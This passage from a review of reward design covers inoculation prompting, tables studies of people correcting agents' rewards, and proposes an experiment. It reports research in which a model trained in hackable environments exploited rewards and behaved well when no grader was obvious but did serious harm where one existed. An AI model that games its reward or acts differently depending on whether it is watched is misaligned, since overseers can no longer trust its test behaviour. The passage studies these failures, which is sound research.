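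Another approach, called inoculation prompting, leaves the reward unchanged and tells the model during training that exploiting it is allowed. A model that cheats is then following instructions, which makes it less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Rogero calls this more successful but says it has known gaps and nobody fully understands why it works.

A successful repair is also hard to verify. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments they knew to be hackable. The model seemed well behaved in tests without an obvious grader but did serious harm in some tests that had one.

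### How close these studies come to the two-way model

The table compares the studies with the model of Amin and colleagues.

| Study | Who corrects | What they observe | Preferences | What carries over to new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 model | The designer | The agent's proposal in each task | Fixed | The agent's knowledge of θ* |
| Booth and colleagues | 30 experts | Trained agents and their scores | Fixed by the game | Often not even the reward, when the layout changed |
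| Gajcin and colleagues | A simulated user | The agent's ten best runs | One fixed rule | Not tested |
| Muslimani and colleagues | 11 practitioners | Fixed video clips | Fixed choices by one expert | Not tested |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | A language model | Scores or videos | Fixed by the benchmark | The method of revision |
| Baldo and colleagues | A language model | Samples of answers during training | A fixed preference model, plus changing penalties | Not tested |
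| Jackson and colleagues | Users and developers | Real use | Those of many users, free to change | The trained model's habits |
| OpenAI | Developers | Real use and training data | Not defined | The unwanted habit |

None of these studies tests the two-way model. When real people rewrote the reward, the agent treated each version as final and learned nothing about the person who wrote it. ITERS learns a correction from feedback, but its user was simulated and the written reward it corrected never changed. He and Dragan's driving study came closest, since its agent combined the evidence from every version the experts wrote, but the experts gave no demonstrations and worked on only one kind of task. So no experiment has shown whether a person and an agent who both correct the same fault overshoot as the courier robot and its designer did.

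An experiment could test this by giving three groups of people the same series of tasks. In the first group, only the person would change the reward. In the second, only the agent would adjust, by learning from demonstrations. In the third, both would adjust. The researchers would assign each person a true reward and pay her according to it, so they could count the losses she failed to notice. At the end, they would delete every patch to the reward and set new tasks, to see what the agent had learned about her preferences and what the patches had been hiding.

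Training time is probably one reason such experiments are rare. Muslimani and colleagues had people tune rewards without training agents because most reward design tools take too long to retrain an agent while a participant waits. A street map as small as the courier's would avoid this problem, since a computer can find the best route under a new reward almost instantly.
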